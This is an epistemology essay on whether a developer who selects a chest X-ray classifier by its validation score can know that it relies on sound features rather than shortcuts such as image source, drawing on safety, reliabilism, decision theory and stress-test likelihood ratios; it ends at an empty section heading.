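Avram Hiller and Ram Neta built a similar case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it to show that no safety condition can exclude every kind of lucky belief. Smith has good but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford. From this he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy, though he knows nothing about Brown. Brown has no musical talent, so the either-or claim is true in every nearby world. Smith's belief is therefore safe, but it is true for a reason unrelated to his evidence. A developer whose belief is safe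 only because she habitually uses one seed is in much the same position.

Some philosophers also doubt that knowledge requires safety. In Juan Comesaña's 2005 case, a host has a helper direct guests to his Halloween party and secretly tells the helper to have the party moved if a man named Michael turns up. One guest nearly comes disguised as Michael but changes his mind. The helper tells him where the party is, and he seems to know, although his belief could easily have been false. *Safety*, a book chapter that responds to this case, modifies the condition and argues that some version of it is plausibly necessary for knowledge. If Comesaña is right, showing that the developer's belief is unsafe would count against her knowing but would not prove that she doesn't know.

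### The chosen model and these weights

Whether her belief is safe also seems to depend on how she states it. If she believes "the model I chose uses sound features", she could easily have been wrong, because she could easily have chosen another model. But she might point to the file on her disk and believe "these weights use sound features". The weights are a fixed list of numbers that define a fixed function from images to answers. Whether that function responds to lung disease or to image source is a mathematical fact about it, and it could not have been otherwise. (Whether a feature is *sound* also depends on the hospitals, so her belief about the weights is not strictly a necessary truth. But a change at the hospitals is a different risk from a bad pick.)

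If she had picked one of the six shortcut classifiers, her false belief would have been about those weights, not the ones she actually chose. She therefore has no false belief about the chosen weights in any close world, and her belief that they use sound features counts as safe. That cannot be right, because she could then turn a lucky belief into knowledge by pointing at a file.

Sensitivity does no better, because it depends on what she would have believed if these weights had relied on image source. If they could not have, there is no possible world in which to test her belief. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, argue that sensitivity and safety both make knowledge of necessary truths trivial. Someone who believes a correct sum because a broken calculator happened to display it would pass both tests.

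The usual repair is to look at other beliefs the same method would have produced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this is needed with the example of a man who looks at a real barn surrounded by fakes and thinks "that is a barn". If being a barn is essential to the structure in front of him, it could not have been a fake. But he could easily have looked at a fake and thought the same of it, and this false belief counts against him. Pritchard extended his condition along these lines to cover necessary truths. One of Williamson's formulations also counts false beliefs in similar propositions that a person forms on a similar basis.

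The developer's method is to run the pipeline, take the top scorer and believe that its weights use sound features. Each of the 20 possible picks would have led her to a different belief, because each belief would have been about different weights. Fourteen of these beliefs would have been true and six false. She could easily have formed any of them, so under the repaired test her belief about the weights she has is unsafe, as is her belief about "the model I chose".

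A variation on Saul Kripke's colored-barn example shows that the repair is needed even for beliefs about "the model I chose". Suppose that, by coincidence, all six shortcut classifiers came from even-numbered seeds and the developer picked seed 7. She believes "my classifier came from an odd-numbered seed and uses sound features". Without the repair, this belief is safe, because it would have been true in any case where she might have held it. But her belief "my classifier uses sound features" is unsafe, since she could have picked an even-numbered seed. She would therefore know the longer claim but not the shorter one that follows from it. With the repair, neither belief is safe, because the same method could have led her to believe falsely that she had a sound classifier from an even-numbered seed.

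The verdict now depends on what counts as her method, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. If the method is "train with seed 7 and trust the result", it produces one belief, which is true. If it is "trust any X-ray classifier that validates well", it also covers the COVID-19 detectors, and many of the beliefs it produces are false. "Run this pipeline and take the top scorer" seems the fairest description, because it includes what gave her a reason to trust the classifier and leaves out the seed number, which gave her none.

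That choice is reasonable, but safety theorists need not accept it. Williamson distinguishes bases for belief very finely, and counts seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf as different ones. By that standard, validating a sound classifier might be a different basis from validating a shortcut one, even though the developer cannot tell them apart, and the six false beliefs would no longer count against her belief. Williamson accepts that this reasoning is circular, because whether two cases are similar depends partly on whether we would say that the person knows. He says that anyone who used safety as a recipe for deciding who knows what would "very likely get it wrong". Roland and Cogburn doubt that either his repair or Pritchard's succeeds. Safety therefore explains fairly well what is wrong with the developer's belief, but it would not convince someone who thought that the belief was knowledge.

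### Fake barns and disguised mules

The fake barns come from an example that Alvin Goldman made famous in 1976. Henry drives through a region where most of the apparent barns are papier-mâché fronts, looks at one of the few real ones and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is good and his belief is true, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. The developer is like Henry because one of the other classifiers she could have chosen would have fooled her completely. Her odds are better than his, since most of her classifiers are sound.

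Nozick observed that whether Henry can know he is looking at a barn depends on where the fakes are. If they were all in another country, he could know, because if he had not been looking at a barn, he would not have been looking at a fake either. Similarly, the mere existence of a bad model does not threaten the developer's knowledge. Some settings of the weights surely produce shortcut classifiers with excellent validation scores, and someone could train one on purpose, but these are like fake barns abroad if her own pipeline would hardly ever return one. A shortcut classifier on a colleague's laptop does not threaten her knowledge either, unless she could easily have deployed it by mistake.

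Whether her true belief is lucky depends on whether her way of getting a model could easily have given her a bad one. Suppose she decides before training starts that she will deploy the seventh classifier, whatever its score. The six shortcut classifiers in her folder were then never candidates, but the seventh run could easily have produced another one like them. Her belief is therefore still lucky, and the luck comes from the training rather than from her choice of model.

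By contrast, the danger of error is remote in Fred Dretske's 1970 example. A father at the zoo sees striped animals in the zebra pen and tells his son they are zebras. Mules painted to resemble zebras would look the same to him. Dretske thought the father knows they are zebras but does not know that they are not painted mules. Sensitivity gives the same result. If the animals were not zebras, the pen would probably hold some other species and the father would notice, but he would not notice if they were painted mules.

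This is odd because being a zebra rules out being a painted mule. Most philosophers accept a principle called closure, roughly that someone who knows one thing, and knows that a second follows from it, can come to know the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure*, those who reject closure argue that doing so resolves several other puzzles. But rejecting it has strange results for models. By the standard of sensitivity, the developer whose pipeline never learns shortcuts could know that her classifier uses sound features, yet not know that it isn't a shortcut classifier with a good score.

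Safety avoids this result when the danger is remote. Zoos have little reason to paint mules, so the father could not easily be wrong about either claim. Vandenburgh applies the same reasoning to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to change a model's answer. Almost any model is open to such attacks, but this does not prevent users from knowing that its outputs are correct unless an attack is likely enough.

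The father also has some background knowledge about zoos. The developer would need similar knowledge about her pipeline, such as how it assembled its images, before she could treat shortcuts as a remote possibility. She has good reason to take shortcuts seriously if the positive and negative X-rays came from different collections.

### When nearly all the candidates are sound

If a developer picks a classifier at random, she is less likely to pick a bad one when a larger share of them are sound. Whether this also makes her belief safe depends on how strictly safety is defined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes strong safety, which allows no false belief in the closest worlds, from weak safety, which requires the belief to be true in the overwhelming majority of nearby worlds.

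| Sound candidates | Risk of a bad pick | Strongly safe? | Weakly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 30% | No | No |
| 19 of 20 | 5% | No | Unclear |
| 9,999 of 10,000 | 0.01% | No | Yes |
| All | 0% | Yes | Yes |

Even with 9,999 good classifiers and only one bad one, the belief is not strongly safe, because picking the bad classifier is as close a possibility as picking any of the others. It would have taken only a different random number. Pritchard's version of safety probably gives the same result, since it allows no errors in very close worlds.

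Weak safety lets more true beliefs count as knowledge, but lotteries pose a problem for it. Someone who holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets has excellent reason to believe it will lose. Many philosophers think she doesn't know this before the draw, although her belief is true in almost all nearby worlds. If a one-in-10,000 chance of winning stops her from knowing, the same chance of a bad classifier should apparently stop the developer. But we usually say that someone who reads the winning number in a newspaper knows it, even though newspapers probably misprint results more than once in 10,000 times.

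A low risk for each model can also add up. Suppose a company makes 10,000 independent picks, each with a 0.01% risk of choosing an unsound classifier. The chance that all of the chosen classifiers are sound is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. If someone at the company knew of each classifier that it was sound, she could apparently combine this knowledge and know that all of them were, even though at least one is probably unsound.

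Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, argues that whether a belief is safe depends on whether error is a close possibility, not on how probable error is. He accepts that in extreme cases people know things that were objectively improbable. A company could therefore know that all its classifiers were sound, but only if picking a bad one was not a close possibility. Picking at random makes it a close possibility, however rare bad picks are.

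Vandenburgh suggests nearly the opposite, that a possibility counts as close when its probability is above some threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the developer's belief would be unsafe if 19 of 20 models used sound features and safe if 9,999 of 10,000 did. This fits the way people rely on instruments and newspapers, but it has the same problem with lotteries, and the theory doesn't specify what the threshold should be.

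With 14 of 20, the belief is unsafe on every version of the safety condition, so the choice between versions matters only for much better pipelines. At 9,999 of 10,000, a reliabilist, who judges a belief by how often the method behind it produces true beliefs, would be more willing to credit the developer with knowledge.

The last row of the table raises a different difficulty. A second developer might have a pipeline that returns only sound classifiers, perhaps because all her images came from the same hospitals. She runs the same checks as the first developer, gets the same score and doesn't know that her pipeline is better. Only her belief is safe, even though both developers have the same evidence.

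Everyone depends on the kind of good fortune that this may seem to reward her for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no theory of knowledge that allows for fallible evidence can remove all luck. Someone whose eyes work well is lucky compared with a victim of systematic deception, but she still knows what she sees. On this view, the second developer is lucky to have a pipeline that makes her belief safe, but given that pipeline, her belief is not true by luck.

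The developer may still be unable to tell that she knows the model uses sound features. Richard Feldman argued that people can dismiss the worry about lucky true beliefs because they have rarely found themselves holding one. Mylan Engel replied that many such cases are invisible to the people in them. Henry, for example, will probably never stop to look behind the barns. Similarly, a developer's good record with earlier models is weak reassurance, because she would see no sign of a shortcut that kept working.

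### Diagnoses, scientific claims and models

Two arguments about luck in machine learning come close to the developer's case, but each is about a different belief.

Vandenburgh asks when a user can trust a model's output, such as a diagnosis, by which he means treating the output as enough for belief. He argues that high accuracy does not justify this trust. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right about 98% of the time, even if its answers have nothing to do with who is ill. He compares relying on such statistics to a well-known legal example in which the Blue Bus company runs 80% of a city's buses. If a bus causes a crash, it probably belongs to Blue Bus, but a court should not hold the company liable on that basis alone.

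He then argues that people should stop inquiring and act only when they know. A trustworthy model must therefore put its users in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and knowledge requires safety. A correct COVID-19 diagnosis is unsafe if a healthy patient positioned the same way could easily have received it too.

Deciding which cases are similar is difficult. Vandenburgh points out that if a patient had stood a few centimeters to one side, almost every pixel of the image might have changed, although hardly anything else would have. Conversely, a hacker could replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, so that two very different situations produced identical images. Grote and colleagues call this use of philosophical conditions on knowledge promising, but note that it remains an open question how far those conditions fit good statistical practice.

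Oh and Jin's scientist had better evidence than a validation score. Her model predicted a phenomenon perfectly and came with an accurate explanation of how the model worked. The other model she could have been given would have provided both as well, but it works differently from the phenomenon. She was right about how the phenomenon works only because she happened to be "handed the structure-matching model".

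The three cases differ in what might easily have been otherwise:

| Who holds the belief | What the belief is about | What varies in the nearby cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vandenburgh's user | One output of the model | The patient and the image |
| Oh and Jin's scientist | How the phenomenon works | How the model reaches its answers |
| The developer | Which features the model uses | Which model the pipeline returns |

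Vandenburgh's argument keeps the model fixed, so it cannot by itself show that the developer's belief is lucky. Testing that requires keeping the hospitals fixed and varying the model.

Oh and Jin's argument already varies the model, but their scientist has an accurate explanation of her model. She may well know which features it relies on, but she lacks a reason to think that the phenomenon works the same way. The developer has only a validation score, so she does not know which features her model relies on. A version of the argument for the developer would replace the scientist's perfect predictions and accurate explanation with equal validation scores, and would replace "works as the phenomenon does" with "uses sound features".

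One premise in their argument is too strong for either case. They hold that evidence cannot justify a true belief if the person would have the same evidence were the belief false. By that standard, the father at the zoo would have no justification for believing that he sees zebras, because painted mules would look the same. Almost all everyday knowledge would fail the same standard. The argument works better if it also requires the misleading alternative to be a close possibility. Oh and Jin provide for this when they say that models ordinarily track their targets by means different from the targets' own.

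The developer's version holds only if her pipeline could easily have returned a shortcut classifier with the same score. This is true by assumption in the example of the 20 classifiers, but for a real pipeline it needs evidence. The 100 copies of BERT scored alike on standard examples but very differently on swapped sentences, which suggests that some pipelines easily return models that differ in how far they rely on a shortcut. This does not show that every pipeline does, and a developer who trains only one model has no such comparison for her own.

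## Whether a reliable procedure or a high probability is enough

The developer cannot rule out that her classifier is one of the six that rely on image source, but reliabilists think she may not have to. According to the simple version of reliabilism that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. Its owner can expect another good cup tomorrow, while the owner of a bad machine that made one good cup by luck cannot.

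The believer also does not have to prove that the process is reliable. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) repeats Richard Feldman's example of an expert and a novice who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing. The expert could not explain exactly how she recognized the bird, but her belief is justified because her way of identifying birds usually works. A developer whose method nearly always produces sound models seems to be in the expert's position, even though she has not ruled out every shortcut.

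### Grounds for trusting a procedure

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for anyone to check. Under their *computational reliabilism*, researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, and the evidence for that comes from outside the calculation. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the view to machine learning. The original version has four grounds for trust, the first of which combines two kinds of check:

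| Ground | What it checks | Does it add to a validation score? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Whether the program does the intended calculation | Yes, but not about features |
| Validation | Whether results match measurements of the world | Only if the measurements come from new conditions |
| Robustness analysis | Whether models built differently agree | Only if the models are unlikely to share a shortcut |
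| History of use | Whether similar methods have worked before | Yes, if someone would have noticed failures |
| Expert judgment | Whether the assumptions and results make sense | Yes, if the experts know how the data arose |

Durán and Formanek consider some of these grounds stronger than others. They consider expert judgment rather weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, but think it matters more in climate science, where validation data is scarce. They offer no way to measure how much each ground adds.

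Their validation covers more than a validation score, since it includes extending a model to the conditions of its intended use. Their robustness analysis also requires more than retraining with new seeds. In their example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak. One tracked individuals and the other tracked whole populations, so the agreement probably did not come from a quirk of either design. Agreement among twenty classifiers trained on the same images is much less reassuring. Even changing the design may not help, since both networks in the breast MRI study learned the same shortcut from the same data.

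Durán uses a notorious 2016 classifier to show why expert judgment matters. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. To check that it had not memorized the photographs, they retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. The check was sensible, but it could not show why the real labels were predictable. Durán argues that the score gave no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that were not among the network's inputs. A criminologist could have raised that objection without running the network.

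For the X-ray classifiers, the most useful expert might be someone who knew that the positive and negative images came from different collections. Under computational reliabilism, the developer can therefore use evidence beyond a validation score. But she has to collect that evidence, and in the example she has only the score.

### Reliability over a local range

A reliabilist also has to say over which cases a process must be reliable. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, cites an image classifier that recognized vehicles perfectly in typical positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses, for example labeling an overturned school bus a snowplow. Buijsman thinks it is too strict to require reliability over every possible image, since hardly any classifier could then justify a belief.

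Buijsman proposes measuring reliability over a local range. This range covers similar inputs that plausible changes to the actual input could produce, as well as beliefs with similar content. One gender classifier was correct about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% of the time for the group on which it was least accurate. On Buijsman's account, a user could be justified in believing its answer about a white man but not about someone from the lowest-accuracy group.

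The range must not be too small, and the reliability must not be accidental. Otherwise, someone who adds numbers instead of multiplying them would count as reliable when working out 2 × 2. Buijsman also rejects the alternative of describing the process in ever finer detail. If the description may include every factor that affects accuracy, each process is either always right or always wrong, and calling it reliable means only that its result was true.

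If reliability is judged over a local range of cases, a hospital can rely on a classifier for ordinary X-rays even if it would fail on upside-down ones. But this does not clearly separate sound features from shortcuts, because a classifier that relies on image source correctly classifies 94% of similar images at the original hospitals. Buijsman counts reliability as non-accidental when something such as training has adjusted the process to cases of that kind, but training also produced the shortcut. He leaves a fuller account of accidental reliability to future work.

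His proposal is also about justification, which is weaker than knowledge, and about a user's belief in a single output. For the developer's belief about her model, the similar cases are the other models her procedure could have produced.

### Which procedure to assess

Suppose that seed 7 gave the developer a sound classifier, and that 48 of the 50 models she deployed in earlier projects also used sound features. Her success rate then depends on how broadly one describes what she did:

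| Procedure | Sound models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying the classifier from seed 7 | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Deploying a classifier from this pipeline | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Her whole practice of building models | 48 of 50 | 96% |

This is the generality problem again. The seed is too narrow a description of her procedure, and her whole practice is probably too broad, because her earlier projects may have had better data. A driver's summer record is weak evidence of how safely he drives on ice. The pipeline seems the right thing to assess, as it did when the question was whether her belief could easily have been false, but she has no track record for this pipeline.

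Even her record of 50 projects gives only a rough estimate of her success rate. If the projects were independent draws from one practice, a standard 95% interval for that rate would run from about 86% to 99.5%. She could learn more about the pipeline by training many models with it, but only if she could tell which of them were sound.

A success rate can also make a procedure look better at telling sound models from unsound ones than it is. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, take drug development as their guide and call it reliable if it carries effective treatments through to the end and stops ineffective ones early. The developer's procedure passes all 14 sound classifiers but also all six shortcut ones, so its 70% success rate comes entirely from the mix of models that the pipeline happened to produce.

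Ratti and Zuchowski also distinguish reliability in the original setting from reliability in a new one. Researchers in a drug trial record the dose, the patients and the outcomes so that a doctor can judge whether a new patient is similar enough to those in the trial. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to document models in the same way, including where the data came from and which known failures they guarded against. A developer would have reason to expect stable patterns if the training images came from several hospitals and types of equipment, and reason to doubt them if the records showed that the images for each diagnosis came from a separate collection.

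### Certifying a source by its own outputs

A track record is not evidence that a source is reliable if the source's own outputs are used to check it. Jonathan Vogel showed this in 2000 with the example of Roxanne, a driver who has never checked whether her fuel gauge is accurate. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She can also see the reading, so she concludes that the gauge was right this time. After ten days she has counted ten successes and no failures, and she infers that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge is in fact reliable, every step seems justified under simple reliabilism. Yet she would have counted the same ten successes if the gauge had been stuck on "full".

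The developer would be doing what philosophers call *bootstrapping* if she counted her 50 earlier models as sound because they had validated well, and then concluded that models that validate well are sound. She would get 50 successes out of 50 whatever features the models relied on. Her record of 48 out of 50 is evidence that such models are sound only if she checked each one in some way other than validation.

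Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give knowledge before anyone knows that it is reliable. Requiring knowledge of its reliability first would avoid this, but that knowledge must come from some source, whose reliability would also have to be known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* presents the choice as between knowledge that comes too easily and a risk of radical skepticism.

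Durán and Formanek let a researcher rely on a simulation without surveying its steps, but they require anyone who calls a verification method reliable to give reasons. Those reasons may need further reasons, and they admit they cannot say where the chain ends. Grote and colleagues worry that for machine learning the chain may be circular. A history of use and the trust of experts count for most where a field has settled standards, but machine learning often unsettles those standards. Judges, for example, still have not agreed on how much weight to give an algorithm's risk estimates.

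In practice, the developer can stop well short of certifying everything. Roxanne could fill her tank and compare the gauge with the pump. The pump might be wrong too, but its errors probably would not match the gauge's. Ordinary validation checks accuracy in the same way, because the labels do not come from the classifier and a bad classifier would score badly. To check features, the developer needs a test whose result would probably have been different if the classifier had used a shortcut.

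### Strong support without knowledge

Some philosophers would stop asking whether a developer knows that her model uses sound features. Norton (2025) argues in *Science Progresses with Gettier-Like Cases* that scientific evidence can make a claim very likely but never guarantee it, so if knowledge requires truth, scientists can never establish that they know a particular result. He suggests aiming for claims that experience strongly supports, and thinks cases of lucky true belief then lose most of their importance.

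His historical examples are scientists who got lasting results from flawed methods. In 1729 James Bradley explained why stars appear to shift slightly as the Earth moves. He combined the speeds of the Earth and of light by Newton's rule, which Einstein's special relativity later replaced. Bradley's formula survived because the two rules give practically the same angle for this effect. In 1929 Edwin Hubble found that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance. He had misidentified a type of star he used to measure distance, and his ratio of speed to distance was about seven times too large. But the correction changed all his distances by the same factor, so the proportionality held.

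In *Gettier-Like Cases are Successes of Scientific Progress* (2026), Norton adds that tests involving possible worlds are too easy to manipulate. He prefers to judge a method by its actual results. He says scientists treat such lucky successes as benign because later work can correct the method and keep the discovery.

This is a fair description of science, but the comparison helps the developer less than it may seem to. Astronomers could spend decades correcting Hubble's distances without harming anyone, whereas a bad classifier would harm patients before anyone corrected it. Her belief also lacks the strong inductive support that Norton requires, because her validation score does not favor sound features over a shortcut. She would therefore need better evidence even if she avoided the question of luck by no longer claiming to know.

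### A deployment decision

Decision theory needs only probabilities and the values of the possible outcomes. Suppose a sound classifier would benefit a hospital by 1 million dollars, a shortcut classifier would cost it 9 million in missed diagnoses and compensation, and holding the classifier back would cost nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier is sound and $H$ is the harm from a shortcut one in millions of dollars, the expected value of deploying it, also in millions, is

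$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times H$$

This is positive when $p$ is greater than $H/(1+H)$, which for a harm of 9 million is 90%. At 70% confidence, deployment has an expected value of 0.7 − 2.7, a loss of 2 million dollars. At 96% it is 0.96 − 0.36, a gain of 600,000. The developer should hold the classifier back in the first case and deploy it in the second, if those are her only options. Other harms give other answers:

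| Harm from a shortcut classifier (millions) | Confidence needed | Expected value at 70% (millions) | Expected value at 96% (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.40 | +0.92 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | +0.60 |
| 49 | 98% | −14.00 | −1.00 |

She can use the same method to decide whether to keep investigating. Suppose a test could reveal for certain whether the classifier is sound, so that she would deploy it only if it is. With a harm of 9 million dollars and 70% confidence, the test would raise her expected gain from nothing to 700,000 dollars. At 96% confidence, it would raise the expected gain from 600,000 to 960,000 dollars, so it would be worth paying up to 360,000 dollars for the test even though she is confident enough to deploy without it.

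This calculation requires a probability that the classifier is sound, though she does not have to know that it is. The 70% figure assumes that 14 of her 20 classifiers are sound, which she does not know, and the 96% figure comes from projects that may have been easier. If she could defend any figure from 70% to 96%, the calculation would support either decision when the harm is 9 million, depending on which figure she used.

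John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue that people should act only on what they know. This seems too strict, since a doctor may rightly vaccinate a patient who will probably never be exposed to the disease. Defenders of this view usually reply that the doctor acts on something she does know, namely how likely the disease is. By that standard, the developer doesn't need to know that her classifier is sound, but she would need to know roughly how likely it is to be sound, and she doesn't know that either.

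Stanley and some other philosophers also think the stakes affect knowledge. If the developer is 96% confident that her classifier is sound, and it is, she might then know this when the harm is 1 million dollars but not when it is 49 million. This view explains why people become reluctant to say "I know" when a mistake would be serious. It also implies that she could gain knowledge by buying insurance, which is hard to accept. The costs in the table justify the same caution without assuming that stakes affect knowledge.

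### Assertion, blame and the Blue Bus

A developer who believes that her classifier uses sound features may tell the hospital so, as well as deploy it. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know, which would explain why it seems wrong to tell someone that her lottery ticket has lost just because the odds were against it. A developer who is 96% confident can avoid this problem by reporting that figure and where it came from. The hospital can then apply its own judgment of how bad each kind of error would be, which may differ from hers.

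Statistics alone also seem inadequate for blame, as when the only evidence that Blue Bus caused a crash is that it runs 80% of the city's buses. Suppose instead that two companies run equal numbers of buses, and a witness who identifies them correctly 80% of the time says the bus was blue. The probability is again 80%, but many people would let a court rely on the witness. One explanation is sensitivity. If another company's bus had caused the crash, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the buses.

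The share of sound models in a pipeline is like the market share. Even if a developer knew that 96% of the pipeline's models were sound, that figure would be the same if her model were among the other 4%. A test that responded to her model's features would be more like the witness. The expected value of deployment is the same whichever kind of evidence the 96% comes from. Manufacturers reasonably ship parts because the defect rate is low, and a company deploying many models might do the same.

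The difference matters more when someone is harmed. If a shortcut classifier misses a patient's disease, telling her that 96% of such classifiers are sound does not explain why anyone trusted this one. Relying on that percentage also gives developers little reason to examine their own models. Similarly, a small bus company would have less reason to drive carefully if Blue Bus paid for every unexplained crash.

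Smart and colleagues make a related argument about decisions such as lending and sentencing. They accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but say that moral justification also requires that people can contest a decision and hold someone accountable for it. Officials might use a risk score to estimate how many of 10,000 similar prisoners will be re-arrested, but they cannot use it to explain why a particular one would be. Smart and colleagues want human processes around the model that let people challenge decisions.

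Reliabilists can include some of this in their own theory. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts public debate, stress-testing and other collective scrutiny among the signs of reliability, because they let people contest and correct claims about a system. That helps people challenge the system as a whole, but a prisoner wants to challenge his own sentence. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish justifying the use of a model from contesting a decision. To justify its use, developers and the institutions that use the model have to show from its overall track record that it is reliable, whereas the person contesting a decision has to find the error in that one case.

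Even a good track record may not settle how far to trust a system. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI system that is right in 990. Simple reliabilism favors the system whenever the two disagree. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that counting errors leaves out what the errors are like, and that AI systems can make mistakes no human expert would make. They conclude that some of the resulting harm will be nobody's fault, because nobody could have been expected to foresee it, and that patients should be able to get compensation without proving that anyone was at fault.

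Compensation without blame seems sensible for unforeseeable errors. But the developer of the X-ray classifier could not reasonably claim that her error was unforeseeable. Researchers have documented shortcuts in chest X-ray models since at least 2018, so she could have foreseen the risk even though she could not tell which of her classifiers had learned a shortcut.

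## Stress tests as evidence of sound features

To find out whether her classifier relies on image source, the developer needs X-rays on which a classifier that relies on source would give a different answer from one that relies on pathology. She may already have some. Suppose source matches the diagnosis in 94% of her 10,000 validation images, so that a classifier relying only on source scores 94%. The other 600 images are mismatches, such as X-rays of sick patients from the collection that is mostly healthy. The classifier that relies only on source gets all 600 wrong. One that relies on pathology, and is 94% accurate on every kind of image, gets about 564 of them right, even though both have the same overall score.

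D'Amour and colleagues call this a *stratified* test. The tester splits an ordinary test set by some feature and compares the model's performance across the groups. The test takes little work, but the developer must know where each image came from and suspect that the source matters. It also requires some mismatches, which the COVID-19 datasets lacked.

In a *shifted* test, the images come from a different distribution. The developer could collect X-rays from a new hospital where sick and healthy patients go through the same machines. A classifier that relied on source would give nearly everyone there the same answer, so if half the patients were sick, it would be right about half the time. Testers can also create a shift, for example by adding noise to existing images. But a drop in average performance is hard to interpret, because a blurrier X-ray machine could lower a sound classifier's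 accuracy too.

A *contrastive* test changes one thing in an individual image and compares the classifier's answers before and after. DeGrave and his colleagues ran one by swapping the markers on their X-rays. They also swapped random patches as a control, since any edit might slightly change a classifier's output. A stable answer is reassuring only if the classifier also changes its answer when it should. A classifier that labeled every patient healthy would pass every marker swap, so the developer also needs pairs in which the edit adds or removes signs of disease.

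Contrastive tests can separate the shortcuts present in a dataset from those a model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated such tests for text in *UNMASK*. Their system uses a language model to propose surface patterns, such as the presence of the word "never", and tests which ones correlate with a label. It then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and measures how much the classifier's output changes. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Of ten patterns that predicted a label in the training data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. On a separate task, judging whether reviews were positive, the system found no pattern that the classifiers relied on. When a text contains several patterns, though, the system usually removes them together, so some of the effect it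 attributes to one pattern may come from another.

A stress test can be demanding and still not help the developer tell which features her model uses. If she compares accuracy on older and younger patients, or blurs every image, classifiers that rely on source may do exactly as well as those that rely on pathology. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, as it was for the validation score.

### How much a pass should change her confidence

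Suppose the developer finds a test that 95% of sound classifiers pass and only 10% of shortcut classifiers pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. She runs it on the classifier she has already chosen, and it passes. The odds that the classifier is sound were 14 to 6, and they become

$$\frac{14}{6} \times \frac{0.95}{0.10} \approx 22$$

This is a probability of about 96%, up from 70%. Counting gives the same figure. On average, 13.3 of the 14 sound classifiers and 0.6 of the six shortcut classifiers would pass, so 13.3 of every 13.9 passes come from sound classifiers. If her classifier had failed, the probability that it was sound would have dropped to about 11%.

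The value of a pass depends mostly on how often shortcut classifiers pass:

| Shortcut classifiers that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of soundness after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 82% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 96% |
| 1% | 95 | 99.6% |

Raising the share of sound classifiers that pass the test from 95% to 100% would help much less, because the likelihood ratio would rise only from 9.5 to 10.

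The developer rarely knows these pass rates. She can estimate them by training some classifiers that certainly use the shortcut, as the breast MRI researchers did when they tied the diagnosis to the scanner, and counting how many fail the test. If she trained ten and all ten failed, the true pass rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The likelihood ratio might then be only 3.7, which would raise her probability to about 89%. She would need 29 failures out of 29 to put the upper limit below 10%. Even then, classifiers built to rely on a shortcut may be more likely to fail the test than those from her own pipeline, which might rely on it only partly.

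A second test with the same pass rates would raise the probability to 99.5% if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. But the few shortcut classifiers that pass one marker-swapping test will probably pass another for the same reason. If they always did, passing the second test would not raise the probability.

### Severity and sensitivity

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds that passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. She calls such a test *severe*. The shortcut classifiers all pass validation, so validation is not a severe test of whether a classifier uses sound features. The stress test is fairly severe, because 90% of the shortcut classifiers would fail it.

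Marker swaps can severely test whether a classifier ignores the markers, but they hardly test whether it uses sound features, because it could ignore the markers and rely on the image edges. Using the 10% pass rate therefore means assuming that the developer's test covers most of the shortcuts her pipeline might have learned, which is a much stronger assumption than that it works well for one of them.

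Severity also doesn't depend on how common sound classifiers were to begin with. If only one of the 20 had been sound, the same pass would have raised the probability of soundness from 5% to just 33%. Mayo answers this kind of objection by distinguishing how well a claim has been tested from how probable it is, but a developer deciding whether to deploy needs the probability too.

The stress test does more to support her claim to know. Her belief was insensitive when it rested on the validation score alone. With the stress test, if she had picked one of the six shortcut classifiers, it would probably have failed, and she would probably have given up the belief. Strictly, sensitivity requires that she *would* have given it up, so her belief could still be insensitive if she might have picked even one shortcut classifier that passes. Her belief is also closer to being safe, because only about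 4% of the picks that could still have convinced her are unsound.

The result also depends on the particular classifier she deploys, so it is more like the bus witness's testimony than like Blue Bus's market share. If the classifier later harmed a patient, she could at least explain what she had checked.

### What 300 clean pairs show

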